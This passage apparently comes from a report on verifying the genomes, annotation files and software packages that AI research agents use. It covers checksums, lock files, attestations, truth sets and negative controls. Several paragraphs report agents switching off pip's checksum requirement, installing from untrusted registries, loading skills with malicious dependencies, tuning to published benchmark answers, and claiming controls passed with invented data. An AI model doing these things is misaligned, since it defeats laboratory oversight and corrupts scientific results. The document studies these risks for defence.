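Some newer tests use data that is more like ordinary laboratory data. *GeneBench-Pro* has agents carry out genetic analyses of raw data that may contain errors. In OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, the UCLA geneticist Alexander Strudwick Young says the data had technical and quality problems that required careful analysis. But a correct final answer would not necessarily show that the agent had noticed these problems, because its method might have happened to tolerate them.

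An agent can also appear resistant to false data because it ignores the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers edit the data so that the correct answer changes, for example by swapping patients and healthy controls. An agent that works from the data should change its answer, while one that repeats the published finding is probably relying on memory. An agent that relies on memory would not be misled by a falsified dataset, but it would also miss a real discovery. The researchers also dropped four candidate questions because the original data did not support the benchmark's answer.

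## How can a laboratory confirm that it is using the files and packages it meant to use?

Research agents seldom check where a file came from unless somebody tells them to. Ordinary software can do part of this checking, because confirming that a genome file or package is the intended one, and that nobody has changed it, requires no scientific judgement. These checks don't establish whether the contents are correct.

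### Checksums

A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a checksum of 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 checksum.

A laboratory can check a download by computing the checksum of its copy and comparing it with the publisher's. But an attacker who controls the publisher's server can replace the checksum along with the file. The attacker in Sandia's simulation could do the same if the laboratory fetched the checksum over the same unencrypted connection as the file. A checksum that a colleague recorded months earlier is harder to fake.

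A checksum is better than a version number for confirming that a file is the intended one, because a publisher can change a file without changing the version number. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) lists such changes in databases among the main obstacles to reproducing large collections of linked biomedical facts. Its example script requests release v10 of GTEx, a dataset on gene activity, and checks each file against a SHA-256 checksum. If the publisher replaced a file but still called the release v10, the checksum would not match.

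The main limit of a checksum is that it shows only whether a file has changed, not whether its contents were correct to begin with. Every exact copy of the *C. elegans* genome that contains *E. coli* DNA will pass the check. A checksum can also block a correction, because a pipeline configured with the faulty file's checksum will reject the repaired file until somebody updates the checksum.

### An identifier for a whole genome

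An ordinary checksum can be too strict for genome files. Two files containing the same DNA will have different checksums if one has 60 letters per line and the other has 80.

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genetic data, has a standard called refget that avoids this problem. It computes an identifier from the sequence itself, as Yates, Adams and colleagues explain in *Refget* (2021). Refget covers single sequences, such as one chromosome. In 2025, GA4GH approved an extension for whole genomes, called sequence collections, which Campbell, Cezard and colleagues (2026) describe in *Taming the reference genome jungle*. It works as follows:

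1. Compute the refget identifier of each chromosome or other sequence.
2. Make three lists in the same order: the names of the sequences, their lengths and their identifiers.
3. Write each list in a standard text form and compute its checksum.
4. Combine the three checksums and compute a final one, which identifies the whole genome.

Two laboratories with the same genome will get the same result without consulting a central registry, so the method also works for private genomes. If their results differ, the checksums from the third step help to show whether the difference is in the names, the lengths or the DNA.

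Names such as "hg38" and "GRCh38" can't confirm which reference genome a laboratory is using, because they cover genomes with small but important differences, as GA4GH points out. Campbell and colleagues compared copies of this build from six major providers. For chromosome 1, the providers used four names and two sequences, which differed by only two letters out of roughly 249 million. In a wider set of 60 human reference genomes, 28% were duplicates. A laboratory that relies on names could therefore mistake identical genomes for different ones, or miss a difference between genomes that share a name.

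The identifier doesn't show how much two genomes differ. Changing two letters would hardly affect the running example, but it would change the identifier as completely as using the wrong species.

Refget for single sequences is already widely used, and Yates (2026) describes how Ensembl has implemented it. Refget for sequence collections is at an earlier stage. It has a Python package and a public website for comparing genomes, and Ensembl plans its own server.

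### Does the annotation file belong to the genome?

The positions in an annotation file make sense only on a genome whose sequences have the right names and lengths. The sequence-collections standard therefore also allows an identifier for the names and lengths alone. The chromosomes of GRCh37 and GRCh38 have different lengths, so a program that compared these identifiers could reject the combination that misplaces PIK3CA. It would still accept a copy of the right genome whose only change was blanked-out repetitive stretches, because blanking them out doesn't shift any positions.

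A GTF file has no column for chromosome lengths or a genome identifier. FAIRtracks' *seqcol_digest* defines a field, in the description that accompanies an annotation file, for the identifier of the exact genome used to make the file, but this helps only if publishers fill it in.

Until they do, a short script can at least compare the sequence names in the two files. This would have shown that Zhao and Zhang's genome lacked HG183_PATCH, the sequence on which Ensembl had placed PECAM1. The script would also detect "chrMT" in place of "chrM", but not a GRCh37 file used with GRCh38, because the main chromosomes have the same names in both.

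### Lock files

A lock file lists the exact version of every package in an installation, including the dependencies of dependencies. If it also contains checksums, the installer can reject a package file that has changed since the lock file was created. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared seven package managers and found that the contents of their lock files vary widely, so a laboratory should check that its own lock file includes checksums.

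Python adopted a common format for lock files in March 2025. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, pip, the standard Python installer, has been able to write these files since April 2025 and install from them since April 2026. Both features are still experimental. Pip's documentation guarantees a lock file only for the Python version and type of computer used to make it, so a file made on a researcher's laptop may fail on the laboratory's cluster.

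Few people will read lock files. When Willison (2026) locked two packages, pip wrote a file of 519 lines. A lock file is enough to reproduce an installation, but it isn't evidence that anyone has reviewed the packages. If a malicious release was current when the laboratory made the file, the file contains that release's checksum, and every later installation will pass the check. Some Bioconda packages also download data after installation, which a lock file doesn't cover.

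An agent may be able to switch the protection off. Pip normally requires a checksum for every package if any package has one, but version 26.2 added an option to remove this requirement, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026). An agent that gets an error because one package has no recorded checksum could use the option to install that package unchecked. Agents often worked around damaged files in BioAgent Bench, so a laboratory would be wise to forbid them from using the option.

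### Containers by digest

Pip cannot lock STAR or DESeq2, because neither is a Python package. A container image can hold both, along with the system files they need. An image's name includes a label, such as "latest" or a version number, which the publisher can later attach to a different image. Each image also has a digest, a checksum of its contents. A pipeline that requests an image by its digest gets exactly that image or an error.

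A container image's label is easy to mistake for a fixed version. The GTEx script in *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* requests the image "python:3.11.9-slim" with the comment "pinned image", but the contents under that label could still change.

The digest is no use if the image has disappeared. Images are large files that somebody has to store, and rebuilding one from its recipe may not give the same result. A typical recipe starts from a labelled image and uses pip to install a list of packages, and the labelled image or the packages may have changed since the original build. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) tested this by rebuilding images from 5,298 builds recorded in October 2023 and concluded, as their title states, that Docker does not guarantee reproducibility. A laboratory should therefore archive the image as well as the recipe.

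No one seems to have published a count of how many bioinformatics pipelines request containers by digest or verify the checksums of their reference files. The nf-core community, which maintains shared pipelines, offers container support, automated tests and stable releases, according to *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026). But a numbered pipeline release may still request a container by label rather than by digest, or use an unversioned database.

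### Waiting before installing a new release

Most malicious releases of popular packages disappear quickly, so a laboratory can avoid many of them by refusing releases only a few days old. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week.

A three-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out the six research packages in the Hades attack, the malicious releases of LiteLLM (two in March and one in October), and the altered versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework. All of these were gone within two hours. The wait would not have stopped the campaign reported in December 2026, in which some packages had been available since September. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that waiting does little against code that lies dormant, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. A wait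 would still have worked against the October attack on LiteLLM, which used a compromised build system, because waiting helps whenever somebody notices the problem before the wait ends.

Waiting three days to install a new release helps only if someone examines the release in the meantime. Security companies examine new releases whether or not they intend to use them. PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, according to PyPI (2025), but a package that nobody reports stays available.

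Support for waiting periods is recent. Pip, uv and Poetry, the three main Python installers, now all have a setting for them. Conda, which many biologists use because it also handles R packages and other programs, has no such setting. Mamba, a faster alternative to Conda, added one in August 2026.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates. By 30 April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) had set a waiting period, most often seven days. Another project had misspelled the setting, so its intended four-day wait had no effect, and Dependabot gave no useful warning. The share with a waiting period should be much higher now because GitHub made three days the default in July (Willison, 2026). But Dependabot only proposes updates to existing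 projects, so an agent that installs a package from the command line avoids the wait unless the installer has its own.

### Old versions and security fixes

Pinning and waiting both delay security fixes. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that attackers now exploit some flaws within hours of a fix's release, and sometimes before it. If a laboratory keeps a package at its 2024 version for reproducibility, any flaws discovered in that version since then remain unpatched.

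Pinning only a project's direct dependencies can increase its exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found this effect in larger projects when it simulated past installations from npm, the JavaScript registry. As expected, this kind of pinning also left projects with more outdated and vulnerable code. The increased exposure to malicious updates comes from how npm chooses versions, so it may not apply to Python or R. A lock file that covers indirect dependencies should prevent it, since package versions don't change until somebody makes a new file.

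Dependabot handles the conflict by exempting security updates from the wait. YUL, the tool by Sharma and colleagues that makes agents use the latest version, would push an agent towards a release even if it was published minutes earlier, which a waiting period would forbid. A laboratory that wanted to use both YUL and a waiting period would have to define "latest" as the newest release that has passed the wait.

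A finished analysis rarely needs to be online, so a laboratory can keep its old environment in an archived container without network access while updating the computers on which people and agents do new work. If a security fix affects a package in an unfinished study, the laboratory can rerun the analysis with the fixed version and compare the results before switching. Isolation does not make it safe to open unknown files in old software, such as an RDS file in an old version of R.

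Installers offer two kinds of date limit on releases. A fixed date, such as 1 June 2026, restricts later installations to releases that were available on that date, which helps reproducibility. A moving limit, such as "older than seven days", allows fixes to be installed after a delay.

### Restricting what an agent can install

An agent can run an installation command before anyone has read it, so these rules must be enforced independently of the agent. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on projects with altered setup instructions. The agents were far better at noticing a suspicious package name than a suspicious source, and they almost always installed from untrusted registries. The same models could recognise the attacks when asked directly. Adding a short security instruction and an automatic check of each package's name, source and version before installation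 closed most of the gap between recognising the attacks and avoiding them during setup.

For stricter control, a laboratory can keep its own copies of approved packages in a private mirror and configure the agent's computer to install only from there. An invented or misspelled name then produces an error even if an attacker has registered it on PyPI. Somebody has to maintain the mirror, and agents will sometimes need packages that it lacks. If approval takes a week, an agent might write its own replacement, which would be less tested and could introduce new errors.

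Automatic scans can reduce the work of checking software. PoSyMed, a platform for biomedical workflows, scans container images for known vulnerabilities and malware before adding them to its central registry, according to *Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (2026). Such scans look for security problems, so they would not have caught the NMR scripts that read files in the wrong order.

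Approval also has to cover dependencies. In January 2026, researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated an attack on "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a harmless skill can request a package without naming a version. The attacker publishes a malicious version after the skill has passed review, and the next run installs it. Reviewers could not have found the malicious code because it did not exist yet. Pinning the dependency to a specific version would have prevented this with very little effort.

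Finally, a laboratory can let the agent download everything it needs and then block network access while the analysis runs. This is practical because pip can download all the packages in a lock file for later use. The block stops malicious code from sending data out during the run and stops the agent from quietly replacing a damaged reference file with a fresh download. It does not stop code from changing numbers on the same computer. It also prevents the agent from querying live databases, so the laboratory needs local copies.

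### Who signs a package?

A checksum shows that two files are the same but not who made them. A signature also shows who made the file. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code.

PyPI used to accept signatures that maintainers made with their own long-term keys. When it reviewed them, it found that many could not be verified by anyone, as PyPI (2024) explains. The current system gives most of the work to the service that builds the package:

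1. The maintainer tells PyPI which source-code repository and which automated process may publish the package. PyPI calls this trusted publishing.
2. When that process runs, the hosting service, such as GitHub, confirms its identity to PyPI. The maintainer doesn't need to store a permanent publishing token.
3. Sigstore, a free signing system, links a temporary key to the same identity. The process signs an attestation with it, and Sigstore records this in a public log.
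4. PyPI checks the attestation and rejects it if it can't be verified.

The attestation links the file on PyPI to a repository, a build process and often an exact version of the source code. Records that follow SLSA, a widely used framework, can also include the build instructions, settings and dependency checksums, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

A laboratory still has to know which repository to expect. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists three ways to determine this under SLSA: accept the repository named in the first release and look for later changes, ask the producer, or read it in the source code. The first method alone would have flagged the misspelled source in the records of LiteLLM's October release.

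Adoption of trusted publishing and attestations is growing but partial. PyPI reports that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and that 17% of files uploaded that year had an attestation. The 17% is a share of uploads, so projects that publish often count for more. Neither figure measures how many scientific packages have attestations or how many users check them.

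A software bill of materials lists a program's components, usually with their versions. The developer or a scanning tool produces it, and the developer may sign it. The signature shows who issued the list, but not that the list is complete or that the components are sound. The list's main use is to check quickly whether a program contains a package that has turned out to be faulty.

### A valid attestation for a malicious package

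An attestation proves which account and build process made a file. An attacker who controls both can publish a malicious package with a valid attestation. The October release of LiteLLM got its genuine signature this way, and the Hades code contained functions for doing the same.

Raj advises maintainers to distrust every attestation made while an attacker had access and to issue new ones from a clean system. The advice is sound, but a laboratory that installed the package during those hours had no way of knowing that its attestation could not be trusted.

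Attestations still make attacks harder. The Hades attackers bypassed the projects' build systems, so if one of those projects had always published attestations, a release without one would have looked suspicious. Raj also recommends trusted publishing because it removes the need for long-lived tokens. An attacker would then have to take over the build process, which is harder than using a stolen token.

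### What each method proves

| Method | What it proves | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The file matches the one whose checksum somebody recorded | Errors in the original file, or a checksum that an attacker also replaced | Seconds or minutes per file |
| Sequence-collection identifier | Two genomes have the same names, lengths and DNA | Errors in the DNA, and how much two genomes differ | Little computing time, but both sides must use it |
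| Lock file with checksums | The installer used the same package files as before | Bugs or malicious code already in those files | Regular updates and slower security fixes |
| Container digest | The pipeline used the same image | Faults inside the image | Storage for large files |
| Waiting period | The release has been public for a set time | Bugs and attacks that nobody finds in time | Delayed improvements and fixes |
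| Private mirror or approved list | Somebody allowed this package | Faults that the reviewer missed | Staff time, and delays for new packages |
| Blocked network access | The run fetched nothing new, if the block works | Altered results on the same computer | Preparation, and no live databases |
| Signature or attestation | Which key or build process made the file | Bugs and hijacked accounts | Little for the publisher, but users must know whom to expect |
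| Software bill of materials | Which components the producer declared | Omissions, and faults in the components | Upkeep with every release |

### The running example, component by component

For the **reference genome**, the laboratory computes the sequence-collection identifier of its GRCh38 file and compares it with that of the intended copy. Alignment programs such as STAR search an index built from this file. If the agent downloads a ready-made index, checking the genome file doesn't verify the index, so the safest course is to build the index from the checked genome.

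The laboratory records the annotation file's Ensembl release and checksum, and confirms that its sequence names match the genome's. The laboratory also needs the publisher's statement of which genome build the positions refer to, since it can't tell GRCh37 from GRCh38 by the names alone.

The laboratory puts the alignment program and the statistics library into one container image. When it builds the image, it pins their versions, observes a waiting period before using anything new, and checks signatures where they exist. It then refers to the image by digest and keeps a copy of the image in its own storage.

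The gene-set database needs the most care, because an agent may query it through a website that always serves the current version, leaving no file to check beforehand. The laboratory can instead download a dated release of the Gene Ontology, record its checksum and tell the agent to use that copy. The agent can then run the whole analysis without network access, and a later run will use the same gene sets even if the curators have since changed them.

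## How can a laboratory test whether the contents are correct?

To check whether the intended genome, annotation file and packages are also correct, a laboratory has to compare their contents or the results they produce with something it already knows.

### Screening a genome for foreign DNA

NCBI's program FCS-GX searches a genome for DNA that came from another organism. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* describes the steps:

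1. The user supplies a genome and names the species it should belong to.
2. The program cuts the genome into pieces of up to 100,000 letters and looks for matches in a database of 709 billion letters from 47,754 kinds of organism.
3. It extends the matches and works out which group of organisms each piece resembles most.
4. If the user's species does not belong to that group, the program marks the piece for removal or review.

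The matching is deliberately loose. The program takes stretches of 56 letters, drops every third letter, and treats A and G as the same letter and C and T as the same letter. In a gene, the third letter of each group of three can often change without changing the protein, so related species tend to differ there. Ignoring that letter helps the program recognise DNA from a species that the database lacks, as long as the database contains a relative.

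To measure sensitivity, NCBI's researchers cut genomes into pieces and told the program that the pieces came from a different species. It recognised more than 95% of the 1,000-letter pieces in 76% of the tests on bacteria and archaea and in 91% of the tests on animals, plants, fungi and protists. When the researchers hid the true species from the program, the typical detection rate was 81 to 89% for bacteria and archaea but only 17 to 63% for the other organisms. Short pieces matter because 81% of the contaminants the program found in GenBank had 1,000 letters or fewer. Specificity was above 99.98%, so the program wrongly flagged fewer than 2 in 10,000 pieces.

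NCBI then used FCS-GX to clean RefSeq. It removed 548 million letters of foreign DNA from 124 genomes of animals, plants and other complex organisms, along with 30,356 proteins that software had annotated on that DNA. It also dropped 1,284 bacterial and archaeal genomes. GenBank is harder to clean because NCBI needs the submitter's permission to change a record. However, half of GenBank's contamination came from only 161 genomes, and NCBI publishes its screening reports, so a laboratory can avoid the worst genomes without running FCS-GX itself.

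A screen can also go wrong if its database is contaminated. Conterminator, the older program described earlier, flagged 22,013 sequences in a mouse genome because they matched other contaminated entries, such as a "plant" sequence containing mouse DNA. Screens for foreign DNA also don't detect a protein labelled with the wrong function or a gene annotated at the wrong position.

### Truth sets

A known-answer test can check a whole pipeline at once. The best-developed tests of this kind are for variant calling, finding the places where a person's DNA differs from the reference genome. The Genome in a Bottle Consortium has published the correct variants for several people, including a man known as HG002. A laboratory runs its pipeline on his DNA and counts the variants the pipeline missed and the false ones it reported.

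This test would immediately expose a mismatch between genome builds, because most of the reported positions would be wrong. It can also reveal a bug or a changed default that makes the program miss variants. But a high score may only mean that the test was easy. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* (Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best pipelines now score close to 0.999 out of 1, but the widely used version 4.2.1 of the HG002 answers left out both sex chromosomes and 12% of the rest of the genome. The previous version left out even more. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* reports that when the consortium added some of the difficult regions, it found eight times as many missed variants in one set of results.

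Hansen and colleagues have published nearly the whole sequence of both copies of HG002's chromosomes, with no detectable errors in 99.4% of it. In the regions that both benchmarks covered reliably, the new sequence disagreed with version 4.2.1 at 219 variants. Nearly all of these were mistakes in version 4.2.1, so a pipeline tested against that version would have been penalized for identifying those variants correctly.

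Publishing a test's answers also makes it possible to tune a pipeline to them. In 2016, precisionFDA, a research platform of the US Food and Drug Administration, ran a challenge on HG002 before the answers for that sample were public, which made it the first blinded test of its kind (*PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2*). An agent can now improve its score by looking up the answers, or by adjusting settings until the pipeline works well for this one man. A laboratory should therefore keep at least one test sample whose answers the agent cannot see.

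### Spike-ins

A spike-in is material of known quantity that a laboratory adds to its samples before sequencing. *Standardization and quality management in next-generation sequencing* explains that the spike-in goes through the same handling as the sample, so an error in the spike-in probably affected the sample too.

*Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling* describes the standard set for RNA, which consists of 92 synthetic molecules. They come in two mixtures and are divided into four groups of 23, with ratios between the first and second mixtures of 4:1, 1:2, 1:1.5 and 1:1. In the running example, the laboratory could add the first mixture to the diseased samples and the second to the healthy ones. The pipeline should then find the same four ratios between the diseased and healthy samples. If somebody has swapped the labels of the two groups, the unequal ratios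 will be inverted.

But the synthetic molecules have their own reference sequences, separate from the human gene annotation file. If that file swaps two gene names, all 92 results will still be correct.

Good spike-in results do not guarantee that a laboratory will correctly identify the genes that differ between samples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study*, sent the same RNA samples to 45 laboratories, which each used their own methods. Measurements of the 92 spike-in molecules closely matched the true amounts, with an average correlation of 0.964. But accuracy in identifying the genes that differed between very similar samples ranged from 0.100 to 0.837, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Poor sequencing explained some of the low scores. Laboratories also excluded different sets of genes from the comparison, which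 in the worst case removed 78.6% of the genes that really differed.

*Synthetic microbe communities provide internal reference standards for metagenome sequencing and analysis* describes artificial microbial genomes that researchers can add to a sample to check whether a pipeline measures known microbes in the right amounts. This check would probably not have exposed the main fault in the cancer microbiome study, where the pipeline counted human DNA as bacterial. The laboratory would have needed a sample with no bacteria in it to find that fault.

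### Analyses that should find nothing

A negative control is a sample or dataset that should produce no findings. For example, analysis of a sample containing only human DNA should show no bacteria.

The simplest negative control for the statistics step of the running example is to shuffle the labels "diseased" and "healthy" at random. This removes any real difference between the groups, so any genes the software still reports are false positives. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, did this 1,000 times with 109 samples taken from melanoma patients before or during immunotherapy. DESeq2, the statistics library in the running example, had an 85% chance of finding more genes in a shuffled dataset than in the real one, and edgeR, its main alternative, had a 79% chance. Of the 319 genes that edgeR reported from the real data,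 194 also turned up in at least half of the shuffled datasets.

The false genes also seemed biologically plausible, because many of them had immune functions, as a researcher would expect in patients on immunotherapy. The genes with the largest apparent differences were more likely to be false, so a laboratory that picked them for follow-up experiments could have wasted its money.

Li and colleagues traced the problem to a few extreme values, which do not fit the statistical distribution that DESeq2 and edgeR assume. They recommended an older method, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the values. *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* accepts the criticism of the two libraries but disputes the claim that Wilcoxon beats the other alternatives, because the partly simulated data behind that claim did not contain true negatives.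 Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*, found that limiting the extreme values removes much of the problem, so laboratories may not have to give up DESeq2 and edgeR.

Shuffling works best with many samples. With four diseased and four healthy samples, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, too few for a reliable estimate of the false-positive rate. Shuffling also measures only false findings. In *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"*, Li's group points out that fully shuffled data contain no real differences for the software to miss. *Not every gene is special* describes how to get around this by adding known differences to the data after shuffling.

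Another negative control tests the reference genome. *The quantitative impact of read mapping to non-native reference genomes* describes aligning the same *E. coli* data to the correct strain's genome and to a different strain's genome, and comparing the two sets of counts as if they came from different experiments. Because the data were the same, DESeq2 should have found no differentially expressed genes, but it reported 15. A laboratory could use the same method to see how much a new genome release or annotation file changes its results.

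### Relations that must hold

Often nobody knows the right answer for the data at hand, but users still know how two answers should relate. In a network of two-way roads, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a program gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong. Programmers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) introduced it to biology.

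Several such relations apply to the running example:

- Swapping the labels of the two groups should leave every *p*-value from a standard two-sided test unchanged.
- Duplicating all the fragments of one gene should double its count and leave the other counts alone. *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* proposes a test of this kind.
- A database search for genes in categories A, B and C should never return more results than a search for A and B.

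Chen and colleagues found a fault this way in GNLab, a program that simulates how genes switch each other on and off. The user gives each link between two genes a weight from −1 to 1. Adding a link with a weight of zero should change nothing, but it did. GNLab turned the weight *w* into a number *K* = 2000 − 1950 × |*w*|, where a larger *K* means a weaker effect. For a weight of zero, *K* is 2000, which is weak but still an effect. If the controlling gene is at a level of 1000, where an unregulated gene settles under the default settings, the effect on the other gene's production is:

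1000⁴ ÷ (1000⁴ + 2000⁴) = 1/17 ≈ 6%

The program did what its developer had specified, so a test based on the specification might have missed the fault.

They also planted faults in GNLab and in SeqMap, an alignment program, and every faulty version broke at least one relation. The result for GNLab is weaker evidence that the tests detect faults, because all nine faulty versions broke the zero-weight relation, which the original also broke. The original SeqMap had passed every test, so the failures of its three faulty versions can be attributed to the planted faults.

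In *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard*, Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues (2014) applied nine relations to three alignment programs, BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie 2. The table gives some of the results for real human data. In each case, the original reads should have stayed at the same positions on the genome.

| Change to the input | BWA | Bowtie | Bowtie 2 |
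|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the reads | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Duplicate every read | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Remove half the reads | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Raise the quality scores | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Lengthen each read by 20 letters | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Some reads fit several places on the genome equally well, and BWA chose one of those places at random. It seeded its random number generator with the same value on every run, so the choice for each read depended on the read's position in the file. Running the same file twice gave identical results, so an ordinary rerun would not have revealed this dependence on order. Bowtie sets a new seed for each read from the read's name, sequence and quality scores. The order of the reads therefore does not affect its choices, but the quality scores do, which is why changing them moved some reads.

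Shuffling the reads also changed the number of genetic variants that a standard downstream pipeline reported. Discarding the reads BWA had marked as ambiguous did not fully solve the problem, and the researchers had to set a stricter quality threshold. A similar test that changed the order of the input files could have caught the bug in the NMR scripts.

A relation can fail even when the software is correct. When the researchers lengthened the reads, all three programs failed, and they concluded that their expectation had been too strict. Passing proves little about the reference files, because an annotation file with two swapped gene names gives wrong answers that satisfy every relation above.

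### A second database or library

Repeating an analysis with a different annotation file or library can reveal faults specific to one of them. If a gene differs between the tissues when the agent counts with Ensembl but not with RefSeq, somebody should look at how each file defines that gene.

Disagreement is common. Giannoulatou and colleagues cite a comparison of variant-calling pipelines in which agreement was as low as 57.4% for single-letter changes and 26.8% for small insertions and deletions. A laboratory cannot investigate every difference at that rate, so it makes sense to start with those that affect the conclusion.

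Agreement is useful only if the two sources could have made different mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the labels in each of two databases are wrong. If curators worked independently, both labels would be wrong for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the entries. Now suppose that the second database copied 80% of its labels from the first:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 0.25% ≈ 4%

Checking the second database would then remove only about a fifth of the errors. To judge whether two labels are independent, a laboratory has to find out what evidence each is based on. Two labels based on the same experiment or software prediction count as one.

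Two libraries can produce the same error even if they don't share code. DESeq2 and edgeR adjust and test the data in different ways, but both assume that the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, as *Tool choice matters* explains. Comparing their results can expose a bug in one library, but it is a poor test of this shared assumption, which led both to wrong results in the shuffled data. The Wilcoxon test does not make that assumption, so it is a better check, although Li and colleagues found that it needs more than about eight samples per group.

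### How many control genes are enough?

Suppose that a laboratory picks 50 of 20,000 genes at random and measures their activity by another method, such as RT-qPCR, which measures the RNA of one gene at a time. If a fault affects 5% of genes, the chance that any one control gene escapes it is 0.95. The chance that at least one of the 50 reveals the fault is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If the fault affects a single gene, the laboratory will catch it only if that gene happens to be among the 50:

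50 ÷ 20,000 = 0.25%

| Genes affected, out of 20,000 | Chance of detection with 50 controls | With 500 controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 200 | 40% | 99% |
| 20 | 5% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Control genes can reveal broad faults, such as a wrong genome build or shifted rows in a table, but they rarely detect a change to one chosen gene. Adding more controls does not help much. Wang and colleagues had independent measurements for 830 protein-coding genes in one pair of samples, and a random set of that size would have only about a 4% chance of including any particular gene.

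These figures assume that the test always recognises an affected gene and that the laboratory chooses its controls at random. Laboratories tend to choose well-known genes, whose entries curators have checked most carefully, so the real chance of catching a fault in obscure genes is probably lower. An attacker who knows the list can also leave those genes unaltered. Choosing a new random set for each run, and keeping it inaccessible to the agent, would help with both problems.

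A better defence against targeted changes is to check the genes that the conclusion depends on. If the agent reports ten important genes, the laboratory can look up those ten entries by hand and measure those genes again. This takes far less work than checking 20,000 genes, and it covers every false gene on the list. However, it will not find a real gene that a fault has removed from the list. Giannoulatou and colleagues note the same problem in genetics, where a separate laboratory test can expose a false variant but there is almost no systematic way to find missed ones.

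### Checks an agent can run

An agent can do most of this work. It can screen a genome, run a truth set, shuffle labels repeatedly, test relations and repeat the analysis with another annotation file. FCS-GX screens most genomes within ten minutes once its database has loaded, but it needs a server with about 512 gigabytes of memory. Spike-ins are the exception, because someone has to add them before sequencing starts.

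Language models can also look for bugs in software. In *BioTester*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model read what a function was supposed to do, write its own version, and compare the two on a range of inputs. The system caught 85% of 2,441 small faults the researchers had planted in bioinformatics programs. In 194 real programs it flagged 777 functions, but manual reviewers classed only 80 as likely defects. In one false alarm, the original function was a standard formula and the model had merely filled in different values.

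One of the real defects was in fluopy, a program for studying fluorescent dyes. A function that finds the third corner of an equilateral triangle had a minus sign in the wrong place. For the corners (0, 0) and (0, 10), it returned about (−8.66, −5) instead of (−8.66, 5). The developers had written two tests, but both used the corners (0, 0) and (1, 0), where the misplaced sign makes no difference. An agent that ran the program's own tests could have truthfully reported that they all passed.

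An agent's statement that it ran the checks is even weaker evidence. Agents that write papers have used invented data without disclosing it, so a claim that "all controls passed" could also be untrue. Even an honest agent may have run the control with a different file from the one used in the analysis, or loosened a threshold until the control passed. The provenance audit described earlier has a similar weakness, because the same agent gathers the evidence and gives the verdict.

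A laboratory can have a separate program run the controls instead of relying on the agent's account of them. That program should use the same files and container as the real analysis, keep the expected answers where the agent cannot read them, and save the raw output. The laboratory can also test the checks by occasionally planting a fault, such as an annotation file with 5% of its gene names swapped, and confirming that the report lists a failure.

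### When to return to the laboratory bench

Computer checks will not detect some faults, such as an error that every available database copied, so finding them requires a new measurement. RT-qPCR can confirm that a gene's activity differs between two tissues, and Sanger sequencing, which reads one short stretch of DNA at a time, can confirm a variant. If an enzyme's label is doubtful, a chemist can test whether the protein carries out the reaction named on the label.

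These methods still depend partly on the reference files. Both RT-qPCR and Sanger sequencing need short pieces of DNA that match the target, and researchers usually design them from the reference genome. If the annotation file gives a gene the wrong name, a researcher who designs the test from that file's coordinates will measure the wrong gene again, and the result will appear to confirm the wrong name. It is safer to take the sequence from another source, ideally the original experiment that identified the gene.

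Confirmation takes time and material, so no laboratory can do it for every result. It seems most necessary when a conclusion depends on a few genes or database entries, when no independent source covers them, or when somebody is about to treat a patient or start an expensive project based on the result. It is less necessary for a list of 4,000 genes used only to describe a broad response to a drug, because a few wrong entries would hardly change the description. The negative controls that take little time or material should come first, since the shuffled melanoma data showed that the most striking genes can be the false ones.

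## When a component proves faulty, how are the affected results found and corrected?

Some faults are discovered only after a laboratory has published its results. The laboratory then has to work out which results depend on the faulty component, correct them, and tell the people who rely on them. It can do this only if it kept the right records when it ran the analyses.

### What the laboratory must have recorded

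For each analysis, a recall depends on the following records:

- **Versions and checksums** of every reference file and package. The version number links a file to the publisher's announcement, and the checksum still identifies the file if somebody renamed it.
- **The date and web address** of each download.
- **Commands and settings**, so that somebody can repeat the analysis with one file replaced.
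- **Links between files**, showing which outputs came from which inputs.
- **The agent's log**, including the model version, the requests it received and the tools it called.

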